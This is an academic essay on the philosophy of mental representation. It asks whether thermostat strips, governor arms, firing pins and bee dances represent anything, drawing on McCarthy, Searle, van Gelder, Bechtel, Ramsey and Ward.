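Suppose the bend represents something. When the contact is closed, there are at least three candidates for its content: that the room is cold (far content), that the strip is cold (near content), and "switch the heater on" (directive content). When the contact is open, the candidates are that the room is warm, that the strip is warm, and "switch the heater off".

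A description of the world is at fault if it doesn't match the world. An instruction is not at fault when nobody carries it out. The candidates therefore give different verdicts on the same experiments:

| What happens | Heater | As a description of the room | As a description of the strip | As an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room cools to 15 °C | On | True | True | Carried out |
| Someone holds a match under the strip in a freezing room | Off | False | True | Carried out |
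| Someone pushes the contact closed in a warm room | On | False | False | Carried out |
| Someone cuts the wire to the heater in a cold room | Off | True | True | Not carried out |

An experimenter can observe the heater, but it does the same thing whichever of the three contents we choose. Someone who thinks the bend represents the room's temperature can explain the result with the match as misrepresentation, while someone who thinks it represents the strip's temperature can explain the same result without misrepresentation.

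The match separates the two temperatures, and the heater follows the strip's, which shows that the bend responds to the strip's temperature. This leaves open which temperature the bend represents, because a representation can respond to something other than what it represents. The needle of a fuel gauge responds to an electrical signal, yet most drivers would say that it represents the petrol. Breaking a stone similarly separated the number of stones from the amount of rock, but that test was meant to identify the vehicle, the property of the heap that affects the shepherd.

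If we always take a state to represent whatever it responds to most closely, errors become rarer until none are possible. A match that heats the strip cannot make the bend wrong about the strip's temperature, but a fingertip that pushes the strip can. If we then say that the bend represents only how bent the strip is, nothing can make it wrong, but this representation does not help explain why the heater failed to come on.

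Choosing between near and far content is harder when a lamp next to the thermostat keeps the strip 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The heater then comes on when the room is at 14 °C and goes off when it reaches 16 °C, while the strip's temperature still varies between 19 and 21 °C. The device is working perfectly if it is supposed to regulate the strip but is 5 degrees out if it is supposed to regulate the room, and nothing in the metal or the wiring favours one description over the other.

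The best reason for choosing the room is that people buy thermostats to keep rooms warm. Thomson's definition also favours the room, because it requires the processes that use the information to guide behaviour with respect to what the information is about, and the heater is there to act on the room. But heating the room also heats the strip, so we already have to know what the device is for before we can say that the heater acts with respect to the room and merely happens to warm the strip.

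Directive content is difficult to rule out because the strip is both a receptor and a trigger. Low temperatures reliably bend it a certain way, and that bend reliably turns on the heater. Because the bend produces only one behaviour, "the room is cold" and "switch the heater on" always go together. The bend might also have both contents at once. In the match case, it would then be wrong as a description, even though the heater responded correctly to it as an instruction.

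### Does the strip amount to a model?

A control engineer might object that even "the room is cold" attributes too much to the thermostat, because a controller can regulate something without having any model of it. Nothing in the thermostat corresponds to the walls, the heater's power or the sun coming through the window, and it makes no predictions. If the weather is too cold for the heater to keep up, the contact just stays closed. The designer had to know that heaters warm rooms in order to make the contact close in the cold and not in the heat, but the thermostat can work without containing this knowledge.

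One answer is that the bend shares information with the room, so anyone who knows the bend can describe the room more briefly than someone who doesn't. This is true, but by that standard very many things would count as models, including the rings in a tree stump, which share information with the tree's age. Shared information is also symmetrical, so the same standard would make the room a model of the strip, and nobody thinks it is.

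The engineer is right about models if a model has to show how several things depend on one another, since the strip tracks only one quantity. A more elaborate thermostat could store how fast the room usually warms up and use this to switch the heater off a few minutes early. Changing the stored rate would then change when the heater went off, even if the room's temperature stayed the same. This thermostat could naturally be described as having a small model of the room. But the simpler device may still represent temperature, because something can represent a single quantity without modelling what affects it, as a thermometer does.

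### McCarthy's three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy went much further. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that it is legitimate to say that a thermostat has beliefs. His thermostat, like ours, turns the heat on one degree below the setting and off one degree above it. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about other subjects, such as the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo.

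McCarthy holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. But he points out that different thermostats measure temperature in different ways, while the beliefs he ascribes to them stay the same.

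He also describes a fault in his own house. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. In fact a valve had stuck, and neither thermostat was mistaken. Talking about beliefs helped him separate a faulty reading from a faulty response to a good one. The bare criterion does not make this distinction, because it tests only whether changing a state changes behaviour.

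McCarthy wants to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so would help someone trying to fix it. With the wires cut, moving the strip no longer affects the furnace. The strip can then meet the bare criterion only if we also consider what would happen if the wires were repaired.

The three beliefs McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat are all about the room, so he has chosen far content. This choice is useful in practice. McCarthy (1983) discusses an electric blanket's control, which will "think" the entire room is hot if it is left on a radiator. From that description, a user who is cold in bed can work out that the control should be moved, which they could not do if told only that the control correctly represents its own temperature.

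The philosopher John Searle thought this was absurd. In a 1984 radio lecture, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, he recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and hearing the same list of three. He said he admired McCarthy's courage. He had made a more serious objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), where he held that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory that denies this is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument.

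Searle argues that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and that it is hard to see what any of this would mean for a "hunk of metal on the wall". He also argues that if thermostats had beliefs, minds would be everywhere, and a theory with that result couldn't explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. He thinks people are using a metaphor when they say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, and that the metaphor comes naturally because tools extend our purposes.

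McCarthy (1980) replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that he had never claimed all machines have beliefs. He thought we should ascribe beliefs only where this is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. A child who learns that holding a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot" has understood something true about the device. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count no things or one thing, but a number system works better when it includes 0 and 1.

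McCarthy's reply answers the worry that minds would be everywhere, since a telephone or a light switch need not count as having one. It doesn't meet Searle's demand that the difference between the mental and the non-mental be intrinsic to the system. McCarthy's test depends on what is useful to the person describing the system, so an engineer with a wiring diagram and a child with a candle could reach different answers about the same thermostat. Searle relies on a premise about beliefs that McCarthy rejects. Most people would share that premise, but someone can accept it and still think that the strip represents temperature, because the premise concerns beliefs.

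### Representing a temperature without believing anything

In *Comments on "A billion tiny spooks"* (Meaningness, 2015), David Chapman says it is mostly harmless to say that the angle of the strip represents the temperature of the room, though it may add little, because a direct physical connection already explains what happens. He considers knowing that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso very different, because he has never been there and doesn't know anyone who has, so his causal connection with the city is extremely indirect. He thinks it is an unfortunate accident of history that people use the word "representation" for both.

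Thomson sees more continuity between the two, but he also lists things that people can do with representations and thermostats can't, such as storing them in memory, comparing them, combining them into new ones, and activating them when the thing represented is absent. The strip's bend can't be decoupled from the current temperature in this way, so the strip can't keep its 15-degree bend as a record of last night's cold while the room warms up.

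Beliefs also help to explain many different actions. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses an animal that looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. We can describe what these actions have in common by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get food. No single chemical explanation covers exactly the same range of actions. By contrast, a single mechanical explanation covers everything a thermostat does, so attributing beliefs to it reveals no further pattern.

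If the thermostat's problem is that it has so few connections to the world, one remedy is to add more, an idea the philosopher Daniel Dennett explores in his 1981 essay *True Believers*. A simple thermostat has no concept of a boiler and would work just as well if someone connected it to something else. Extra inputs and outputs make its states more specifically about a room and its heating, and make the device harder to use for another job.

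Extra connections also help us choose between near and far content. Suppose an engineer puts three strips on different walls, and a small circuit turns on the heater when at least two of them are cold. A match under one strip no longer keeps the heater off in a freezing room, so the circuit's state can't represent just the temperature of that strip. If the engineer also connects the circuit to the shutters and to an alarm for frozen pipes, and lets other settings decide which of them respond, its state becomes decouplable from any one behaviour, and "switch the heater on" describes its content poorly.

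But other contents are still possible. "At least two of the strips are cold" fits the circuit's state at least as well as "the room is cold", and would fit better if someone used a second match to warm another strip. "Do whatever the settings require when it is cold" fits every response of the heater, the shutters and the alarm. Adding more strips and outputs would rule out these contents too, but an experimenter could then describe the new arrangement in the same way, with a longer list of strips or a longer instruction.

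## The steam-engine governor: when causes run in a loop

A thermostat's heater also warms the strip that controls it, but slowly enough for an experimenter to note the result before the strip warms. In a steam engine with a governor, the feedback is almost immediate. James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps an engine running at a steady speed while its load changes, as when workers start and stop the sewing machines it drives. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the governor was a better guide to how minds work than the digital computer, and that it worked without representations.

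### How the governor works

The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two arms hang from the spindle on hinges, each with a heavy metal ball at the end.

1. The load drops and the engine speeds up. The spindle turns faster, so the balls swing outwards and the arms rise.
2. The rising arms move a linkage that partly closes the throttle valve.
3. Less steam reaches the engine, and it slows down.
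4. If it slows too much, the arms fall, the valve opens and the engine speeds up again.

Van Gelder gives an equation for how the arms move:

d²θ/dt² = ω² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the spindle's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. (Van Gelder uses ω for the engine's speed and multiplies it by a constant for the gearing.) The first term represents the outward effect of the spinning, the second the downward pull of gravity and the third the damping from friction. The equation treats the speed as fixed, as if the arms were disconnected from the valve. A second equation, which van Gelder only outlines, describes how the valve affects the speed.

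When the arms settle at a constant angle, both rates of change are zero and the first two terms cancel:

cos θ = g / (lω²)

With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 38° at 5 radians per second and 57° at 6. Below about 4.4 radians per second, the formula has no solution because the cosine would have to be greater than 1. The arms then hang straight down, and their resting angle no longer depends on the spindle's speed.

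### Do the arms stand in for the speed?

Van Gelder took a representation to be a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards that thing. He thought it was a mistake, though a tempting one, to say that the arms' angle represents the engine's speed. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, the philosopher William Bechtel accepts the idea of standing in and answers van Gelder's four arguments.

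Van Gelder points out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that they describe one without using the word. The valve can't respond to the flywheel's speed directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that could control the valve. To understand the governor, a person first needs to learn that the arms register the speed.

Van Gelder also argues that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make the angle a representation of the speed. Bechtel agrees, so he also requires a user, in this case the valve.

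Next, van Gelder denies that the angle of the arms even properly correlates with the engine's speed, because the arms lag behind the engine. If the speed jumps from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms stay at their old angle of 38° for a moment. Bechtel answers that a representation can be wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who argued that a radiation detector's alarms would represent leaks even if every alarm so far had been false.

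There is a more precise answer to the problem of lag, which Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, takes from work by Nielsen. Solving van Gelder's equation for speed gives:

ω = √[(d²θ/dt² + (g/l) sin θ + r(dθ/dt)) / (cos θ sin θ)]

The arms' angle, its rate of change and its acceleration together determine the spindle's speed exactly, although the angle alone does not. Suppose the arms pass 38° at a steady 0.5 radians per second, and r is 2 per second. The spindle's speed is about 5.2 radians per second if the arms are rising and about 4.8 if they are falling.

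This shows that an engineer could recover the speed from the arms, but not that the valve uses all of that information. The linkage sets the valve's opening according to the arms' angle, so at 38° the valve is equally open in both cases, though it is closing in one and opening in the other.

Van Gelder's last argument, which he considers the deepest, is that angle and speed are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior". He thinks the notion of representation is too simple to describe this relationship. Bechtel sees no reason why something can't stand in for a thing it also changes. A ship's compass supports this view. When the helmsman reads the compass and turns the ship, the reading changes, but the compass still represents the ship's heading.

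Later critics made narrower objections. Anthony Chemero argued that the equations already explain the governor, so talk of representation adds nothing. Haselager and colleagues argued that such talk may help people understand the governor without showing that it contains representations. Bechtel answers Chemero with Nielsen's result, which he takes to show that the equations themselves describe what the arms represent. He replies to Haselager and colleagues that a controller, by its nature, carries information about the thing it regulates and uses that information to regulate it. On his account, even a controller that arose by chance, rather than through design or natural selection, would contain representations.

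In his reply, Bechtel convincingly explains what the arms do. But van Gelder can accept the whole explanation and still ask why a part that does this job must be a representation.

### Holding the arms

Suppose an experimenter clamps the arms at 57° while the spindle turns at 5 radians per second. The valve partly closes and the engine slows down. If she clamps them at 20° instead, the valve opens wider and the engine speeds up. The angle is a full mediator, like the bend of the thermostat's strip.

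She can also clamp the arms at 38°, where they already are, and increase the load. The engine slows down and stays slow, because the valve no longer opens to compensate. This shows that the steady speed depends on the arms being free to move.

Van Gelder and Bechtel would both predict these results. Van Gelder himself explains that rising arms close the valve, and his deepest argument depends on the arm angle affecting the engine's speed. The experiment supports Bechtel if mediation is sufficient for representation, but van Gelder rejects that premise. Bechtel doesn't rely on it alone either, since he also requires the arms to carry information that the valve uses.

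### Unrolling the loop in time

The experiment is harder to describe in terms of direct and indirect effects. These effects are defined by what would happen if the speed had one value while the arms were in the position they would have at another speed. But moving the arms changes the speed, so the speed doesn't stay at the value the definition requires. And if the behaviour of interest is the engine's speed, the same variable is both the first cause in the chain and the final effect.

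The usual solution is to treat each variable as a series of variables, one for each moment. Let X be the spindle's speed, S the arms' angle and B the valve's opening, with a number for the time step:

X₁ → S₁ → B₁ → X₂ → S₂ → B₂ → X₃

Arrows also run from X₁ to X₂ and from X₂ to X₃, because a heavy flywheel keeps much of its speed. No arrow points back in time, so the loop has become an ordinary chain. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar diagram for an agent and its environment, with a separate copy of the agent's state, the environment's state, the action and the sensor reading at each step.

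Some invented rules make the chain easy to calculate. The arms stand at 38° when the speed is 5 radians per second, and 20° higher for each extra radian per second. If the arms stayed at 38°, the engine would keep 80% of any difference in speed from 5 at each step. Each degree above 38° closes the valve enough to lower the next speed by a further 0.02 radians per second, and each degree below raises it by the same amount.

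| | X₁ | S₁ | X₂ | S₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast start, arms free | 6 | 58° | 5.4 | 46° | 5.16 |
| Fast start, arms held at 38° | 6 | 38° | 5.8 | 38° | 5.64 |
| Normal start, arms moved as they would be after a fast start | 5 | 58° | 4.6 | 46° | 4.52 |
| Normal start, arms pushed up once and released | 5 | 58° | 4.6 | 30° | 4.84 |
| Normal start, arms held at 58° | 5 | 58° | 4.6 | 58° | 4.28 |

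The effects on X₃ of starting at 6 instead of 5 are:

- Total effect: 5.16 − 5 = 0.16.
- Natural direct effect, with the arms held at 38°: 5.64 − 5 = 0.64.
- Natural indirect effect, through the arms alone: 4.52 − 5 = −0.48.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the rules are linear. They have opposite signs, whereas a low needle and a coughing engine both make a driver more likely to stop. The flywheel carries the extra speed forward, and the arms take most of it away. If each degree took off 0.04 instead of 0.02, the direct effect would be 0.64, the indirect effect −0.64 and the total effect zero. The better the governor works, the less the starting speed affects the later speed, so someone who only watched the engine could easily miss how much the arms were changing its speed.

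The last two rows show that "changing the angle" can mean different things. After a single push, the engine slows, the arms drop below 38° and the valve opens again, so the effect fades. If the experimenter holds the arms up, the effect grows. If she pushed the arms once and checked the engine much later, she could wrongly conclude that the angle makes no difference.

Raising the governor's arms changes the engine's speed, whereas adding a stone to the shepherd's basket doesn't change the number of sheep in the pasture. But raising the arms affects only later speeds, so X₁ is still 5 whatever the experimenter does to S₁. This weakens van Gelder's argument from mutual determination, because the angle at a given moment can register the speed at that moment without helping to determine it.

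Van Gelder could object that the governor moves continuously, so any division into steps is arbitrary. The length of a step is arbitrary, and different lengths would need different figures. But however short the steps are, the arms can't affect the engine's past speed, so the order of causes isn't arbitrary.

### Following a hidden sun

Another objection to counting the arms as a representation is that they are too closely tied to the engine, since they can track its speed only while connected to it. If the connection between flywheel and spindle breaks, the spindle stops, the arms drop and the valve opens wide, however fast the engine is going.

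The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thinks that representation begins when something keeps track of an object that is out of reach. *The middle distance* (Keer, 2019) collects three of his examples, including an imaginary "super-sunflower" that grows among redwoods. Ordinary sunflowers are popularly believed to turn with the sun, but in Smith's story they stop or droop when the sun goes behind a tree. The super-sunflower keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute. If the sun is hidden for 40 minutes, the flower turns 10 degrees and is facing roughly the right way when the sun comes out.

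While the sun is hidden, it has no effect on the flower's direction, so the flower is decoupled from its present stimulus. If an experimenter twists the stem 10 degrees during those 40 minutes, the flower will face the wrong way when the sun returns.

Another of Smith's examples shows why a looser connection can be useful. A computer stores a string of 32 ones and zeros, along with a six-digit binary code for the number of ones in it. If there are 19 ones, the code is 010011. When a cosmic ray flips a digit in the string, the code no longer matches, so the computer can detect the error. If the code changed automatically with the string, the two would always match and the computer could not detect the error.

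Smith thinks even these examples are too simple to have genuine content. But they show a difference between the governor and the shepherd's basket. Once the sheep have gone through the gate, they can wander out of sight without affecting the stones, and the number of stones still matches the number of sheep.

Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, gives a reason to care about this difference. He argues that cognitive science needs representations to explain how behaviour can be directed at future goals when the senses provide too little information. A state that only follows its stimulus does not help explain this, so Keijzer requires a representation to be part of an internal model that can guide behaviour in such cases.

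His example is a robot that Christopher Longuet-Higgins built to move around on a table. The robot has no sensor for the table's edge. Underneath it is a piece of sandpaper the same shape as the table. As the robot moves, its wheels shift the paper so that its position on the paper matches its position on the table. When a small wheel meets a ridge at the edge of the paper, an alarm calls someone to rescue the robot. The table's edge never touches any part of this mechanism, so if an experimenter moved the paper out of line, the alarm would ring in the wrong place even though the table hadn't changed.

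Bechtel accepts that controllers can work while detached from what they represent. His main example is the body clock, which keeps animals to a daily rhythm even without daylight or changes in temperature. On an early account of the clock in fruit flies, a protein called PER builds up in the cell and then suppresses the gene that produces it. As the protein breaks down, the gene becomes active again, and the cycle takes about a day. Changing the clock changes the flies' behaviour. In 1971, Konopka and Benzer produced flies with mutations in this gene, some of which had shorter or longer daily rhythms and others none.

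Bechtel thinks the governor's arms represent the engine's speed without being detached from it, so he doesn't require detachment for representation. But he thinks a controller that has never been in active contact with something should not count as representing it.

Requiring every representation to work without its stimulus seems too strict. It would be odd if the leech's pressure-sensitive neurons had to keep tracking a touch after it stopped in order to represent it. The requirement is more plausible for the states people use to plan a journey or remember where they left their keys. The bare criterion doesn't distinguish states that meet this requirement from states that don't. To test whether a state is decouplable in this sense, an experimenter has to cut off its input and see whether it still guides behaviour correctly.

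### Is every good regulator a model?

A governor is less obviously a model of an engine than the sandpaper is of the table. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They used "model" to mean, roughly, something that behaves like a simplified version of the system. A theorem showing this would strongly support Bechtel, because anything that regulated well would have to resemble what it regulated.

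The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Virgo and colleagues point out that the proof covers only some good regulators, those that are not "unnecessarily complex". They also note that researchers have built many artificial agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Another problem is that Conant and Ashby measure a regulator's success by how predictable the outcome is, not by whether anyone would want it. A governor that jammed the valve shut would score perfectly by this measure, because the engine would always be at a standstill.

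Virgo and colleagues replace this with a theorem about the beliefs an observer can ascribe to a regulator. It applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. The observer decides which states of the whole system are good, where each state combines a state of the regulator with a state of the environment. She then looks for a set R of good states. R must not be empty, and a system that starts in R must stay in R. If such a set exists, the regulator is a good one.

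R also provides the beliefs. When the regulator is in state s, the observer ascribes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with s:

ψ(s) = {x : (s, x) is in R}

Suppose, for example, that the governor follows the invented rules, the good speeds are from 4.5 to 5.5, and R pairs each of them with its matching angle. R pairs 46° with a speed of 5.4, so when the arms are at 46°, the observer ascribes to them the belief that the speed is 5.4. Someone who believed this and knew the valve's setting would expect a speed of 5.16 at the next step. The arms then move to about 41°, which R pairs with 5.16, so the ascribed belief changes as a reasonable person's would. If R had paired several speeds with 46°, the observer would ascribe only the belief that the speed was one of them.

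By the theorem, a regulator is good, relative to a choice of good states and R, exactly when an observer can ascribe beliefs to it in this way. The beliefs must change consistently with the evidence, and the goal must always be met according to them. This covers the agents with no apparent model, but only because the model can be trivial. In an example from Virgo and colleagues, a doorstop has just one state, so its ascribed belief is always that the world is somewhere in R. They agree that it may not be a good idea to take this interpretation seriously. A detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, is at the other extreme.

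The governor's arms pass both the bare criterion and the theorem's test. The criterion is stricter than the theorem when applied to the doorstop, because the doorstop has only one state and so has no second setting to compare.

But the theorem doesn't settle whether the arms represent the speed in the sense that van Gelder and Bechtel dispute. Virgo and colleagues say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the regulator, and that another observer could ascribe different ones. Their definition of good regulation also treats the two halves of the system almost identically, so an observer could call the engine the regulator and ascribe to it beliefs about the arms. Bechtel has a reason to prefer the usual description, because the arms and their linkage are there to control the engine, while the engine is there to drive machinery.

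## Firing pins, hearts and power switches: mediators that seem to represent nothing

Almost nobody thinks that a gun's firing pin represents anything, though people can reasonably disagree about whether a governor's arms represent the speed of an engine. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin shoots forward and strikes the cartridge, and the gun fires. If an experimenter blocks the pin, pulling the trigger doesn't fire the gun. If she drives the pin forward by hand, the gun fires without anyone touching the trigger. As with the thermostat's strip, the trigger's whole effect on the gun's firing runs through the pin.

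An animal's heart beats faster when a predator appears, and the animal runs more slowly if something holds its heart rate down. A motor neuron carries signals from the spinal cord to a muscle, and the muscle contracts if an experimenter stimulates the neuron directly. A heater can run only if its power switch is on. Nothing about the room affects the switch, so it may meet only the bare criterion. The firing pin, the heart and the motor neuron are full mediators, so requiring full mediation would exclude at most the switch.

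A defender of the test could accept that all of these are representations, but then the claim that brains contain representations would mean little more than that brains have parts that help cause behaviour.

### The job description challenge

The philosopher William Ramsey complains in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), that people in much of cognitive science increasingly use "representation" to mean "little more than 'inner' or 'causally relevant' state." He argues that this standard makes a theory of the mind without representations almost inconceivable, because any mechanism that produced behaviour would have inner states that responded to inputs and affected outputs. Yet the claim that minds use representations was supposed to be a discovery that could have turned out false.

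Ramsey therefore asks anyone who posits a representation to explain what it does that makes it function as one. He calls this the job description challenge. Suppose a biologist calls some structure in the body a pump but says only that it absorbs a chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so the biologist has described a sponge, even if the structure is vital to the body. In the same way, a psychologist who says only that a state passes on causal influence has described a relay and hasn't explained what makes the state a representation.

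Explaining what a state represents does not meet the challenge. A compass needle's content comes from the way its position depends on magnetic north, but the needle functions as a representation because travellers use it to find their way. Someone could fully understand the dependence without knowing about the use. Nobody inside the brain reads its states as a traveller reads a compass or a driver reads a fuel gauge, so a theory has to describe the use of inner states in mechanical terms. But the theory also fails if it reduces their use to something that happens almost everywhere.

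Ramsey finds the second fault in a definition that the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed in 1980. Under this definition, X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey objects that his digestion takes a cold beer as input and its behaviour then depends on what he has already eaten, but the beer doesn't designate that food.

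Ramsey offers no definition of his own. He thinks the everyday concept of representation covers a cluster of loosely similar things, so he asks whether a state's role is recognisably representational. An obvious objection is that scientists are free to give words technical meanings. Ramsey replies by imagining a theorist who claims that representations cause most diseases, but uses the word to mean viruses and bacteria. The theory might explain illness very well, but the notion of representation would contribute nothing to the explanation.

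This answer works for viruses and firing pins, where nearly everyone agrees. It helps less with the governor's arms, because people disagree about them even though they all understand the everyday concept. Ramsey admits that his method depends to some degree on a judgement call.

### Are receptors only relays?

Ramsey's main target is the receptor, a state that some condition in the world reliably switches on. Neuroscientists often say that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges because the cells fire reliably when an edge is in view. But the immune system also responds reliably to infections, and nobody would say its role is to represent them. Ward (2026) reports this argument of Ramsey's in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*.

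One way to strengthen the receptor notion is to require that the state be part of the system because of what it responds to. Dretske (1988) proposed a condition of this kind. Ramsey thinks the firing pin meets it, since gunmakers include the pin because it links the trigger to the shot. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, describes a similar example, in which a spark plug mediates between a car's accelerator pedal and its drive shaft. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, reports another, in which Ramsey plants a tree in his backyard for shade. The length of the tree's shadow depends on the position of the sun, and he plants the tree because of that dependence. But he uses the shadow to keep cool, not to find out where the sun is.

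In each example, the reliable dependence already explains what happens, and talk of representation adds nothing. Ramsey draws the same conclusion about edge detectors, but several philosophers disagree with him on that case.

Sprevak accepts that the firing pin and the spark plug are counterexamples to Dretske's condition. But he points out that Ramsey counts the parts of an internal model as genuine representations. Such a model shares its structure with something in the world, and the system uses it as a substitute for that thing when solving a problem, as a rat might use an inner map of a maze. Sprevak argues that an edge detector can also be a substitute, because the visual system uses the detector's activity in place of the edge when working out what is in front of the person. This helps to explain why the person gets around successfully. A firing pin doesn't represent anything in this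 way, because a gun has no internal model for it to be part of.

In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) argues that receptors don't really differ from the models Ramsey accepts as representations. Any state that meets the conditions for one also meets the conditions for the other, so Ramsey can't accept models and reject receptors. But Morgan also thinks that plants contain such states. He concludes that even if these states are genuine representations, they are not distinctively mental, and that explaining memory or imagination will take a richer notion of representation.

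Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, questions whether the everyday concept matters at all. He thinks that scientists can stipulate what they mean by a term, within limits, and should then judge it by how well the resulting theory explains the data. On his proposal, a detector becomes a mental representation when it meets three conditions:

1. It helps to explain intelligent behaviour, as part of a system that produces such behaviour.
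2. It guides behaviour partly through its representation-like capacities, for example by affecting how the system acts towards the very things it detects.
3. It has this role because of distinctively cognitive processes, such as certain kinds of learning.

The firing pin doesn't meet Rupert's conditions because a gun doesn't behave intelligently and the pin didn't get its role through learning. But he takes no position on whether detectors outside minds are representations. He explains what makes a representation mental, which is a different question from the one Ramsey asked about the firing pin.

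*Representation Re-construed* defends the receptor notion by looking at when scientists apply it. It proposes that a receptor represents its cause only if it belongs to a mechanism that produces behaviour in something we see as an organism with goals. Cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies qualify, because we readily see the frog as trying to eat. A gun's firing pin doesn't qualify, because it is hard to see a gun as having goals. Herbert, a robot that wandered around an MIT laboratory collecting soda cans, is a borderline case, since people differ in how willing they are to say it has goals.

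This proposal probably describes how scientists talk, but it doesn't exclude every unwanted mediator. It excludes the heart, because pumping blood is a background condition for behaviour and not part of the mechanism that produces it. But suppose a painful touch makes a motor neuron fire, which makes the animal's leg pull back. The touch reliably causes the firing, the neuron is part of what moves the leg, and avoiding injury is one of the animal's goals. On this proposal, then, the motor neuron seems to represent the touch.

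Ward lists the philosopher Rosa Cao among those who think Ramsey dismisses receptors too quickly, but also quotes Cao's concession that researchers sometimes overuse talk of representation as shorthand for causal intermediaries.

None of these replies relies on causal mediation alone, because each also requires something else, such as a place in a model or a history of learning. In an online discussion, *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, one commenter objected that a representation is partly a causal mediator of behaviour. Another answered that Ramsey denies only that mediation is sufficient, which is compatible with the first commenter's point.

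### One outcome, several behaviours

Ward leaves the dispute about receptors open and looks at the other end of the causal chain, at directive states, which shape what a system does, whether or not they also carry information about the world. Some of these, such as desires and intentions, are clearly representations. Others are only triggers, which reliably cause one particular behaviour. Her standard example of a trigger is the heart. She follows the philosopher Carolyn Price, who wrote that it would be unnatural to describe the heart as telling the blood to distribute oxygen. Similarly, a motor neuron's firing causes a muscle to contract without representing a command to contract it.

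Ward separates representations from triggers by asking what we gain by saying that a state represents something to be done. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or pick it from the garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash they have. These actions share no single movement, and the intention explains why they all lead to the same result. If a state always produces the same behaviour, an ordinary causal explanation is enough.

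She concludes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. Such a state is decouplable from any particular behaviour, which differs from being decouplable from the present stimulus, as the super-sunflower was while the sun was hidden. The different behaviours need only be possible, so a brain state that has always produced a grasp through the same finger movements still counts as a representation if it would use other movements after the person lost a finger.

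The heart fails the test because it can circulate nutrients only by contracting and moving the blood. The motor neuron also fails, because it can make its muscle contract only by firing and releasing a chemical at its junctions with the muscle. Ward also denies that the governor's arms are a directive representation of how far the valve should open, since they can move the valve only through their linkage. This leaves open whether the arms describe the engine's speed, the question on which van Gelder and Bechtel disagreed.

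Some philosophers seem to hold the opposite view. In David Lewis's signalling games, a sender observes the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on it. Several authors who build on Lewis's work say that the signal is a command if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and a description if the response varies with the situation. Ward replies that these authors start with something they already take to be a signal and ask what kind it is. If a fixed response were enough to make something a representation, the heart would count as commanding the blood.

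### Bees in a crosswind

Ward applies her account to the honeybee's dance, which leads other bees to a source of nectar. She takes the example from Price and agrees that the dance is a directive representation, but for a different reason, which is that it can bring bees to the same place through whatever flight the wind requires. To see how this could be tested, suppose the nectar is 700 metres north of the hive and a bee flies at 7 metres per second through the air. On a calm day, the dance makes her head due north. If the wind blows from the west at 3 metres per second, she has to head about 25° west of north to reach the same place.

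If real bees make this correction, the same dance leads to different flights but the same outcome, so it passes Ward's test. If bees instead always headed due north after this dance, the crosswind would carry them 300 metres east during the 100 seconds it takes to cover the distance. They would miss the nectar, and the dance would be a trigger for them.

Changing the dance changes where both kinds of bee fly, so the bare criterion doesn't distinguish them. They also behave identically on calm days, so an experimenter has to vary the wind to see the difference. Even then, the dance itself is the same in both cases. The correction for wind happens in the flying bee, so whether the dance is a representation depends on what its user can do with it. The result is also compatible with the dance having descriptive content, namely that there is nectar 700 metres to the north. Ward makes a similar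 point about the markings on flowers, where choosing between "land here" and "here is the pollen" probably depends on biological details.

A more serious problem is deciding when two behaviours are different. Ward discusses an objection, suggested to her by Ramsey, that a heart beating 80 times a minute is doing something different from one beating 90 times. If so, the heart can circulate nutrients in more than one way, and it passes the test. The objection has some force, because a faster heartbeat during exercise helps supply the extra oxygen that muscles need. A motor neuron can likewise release its chemical at different junctions with the same muscle.

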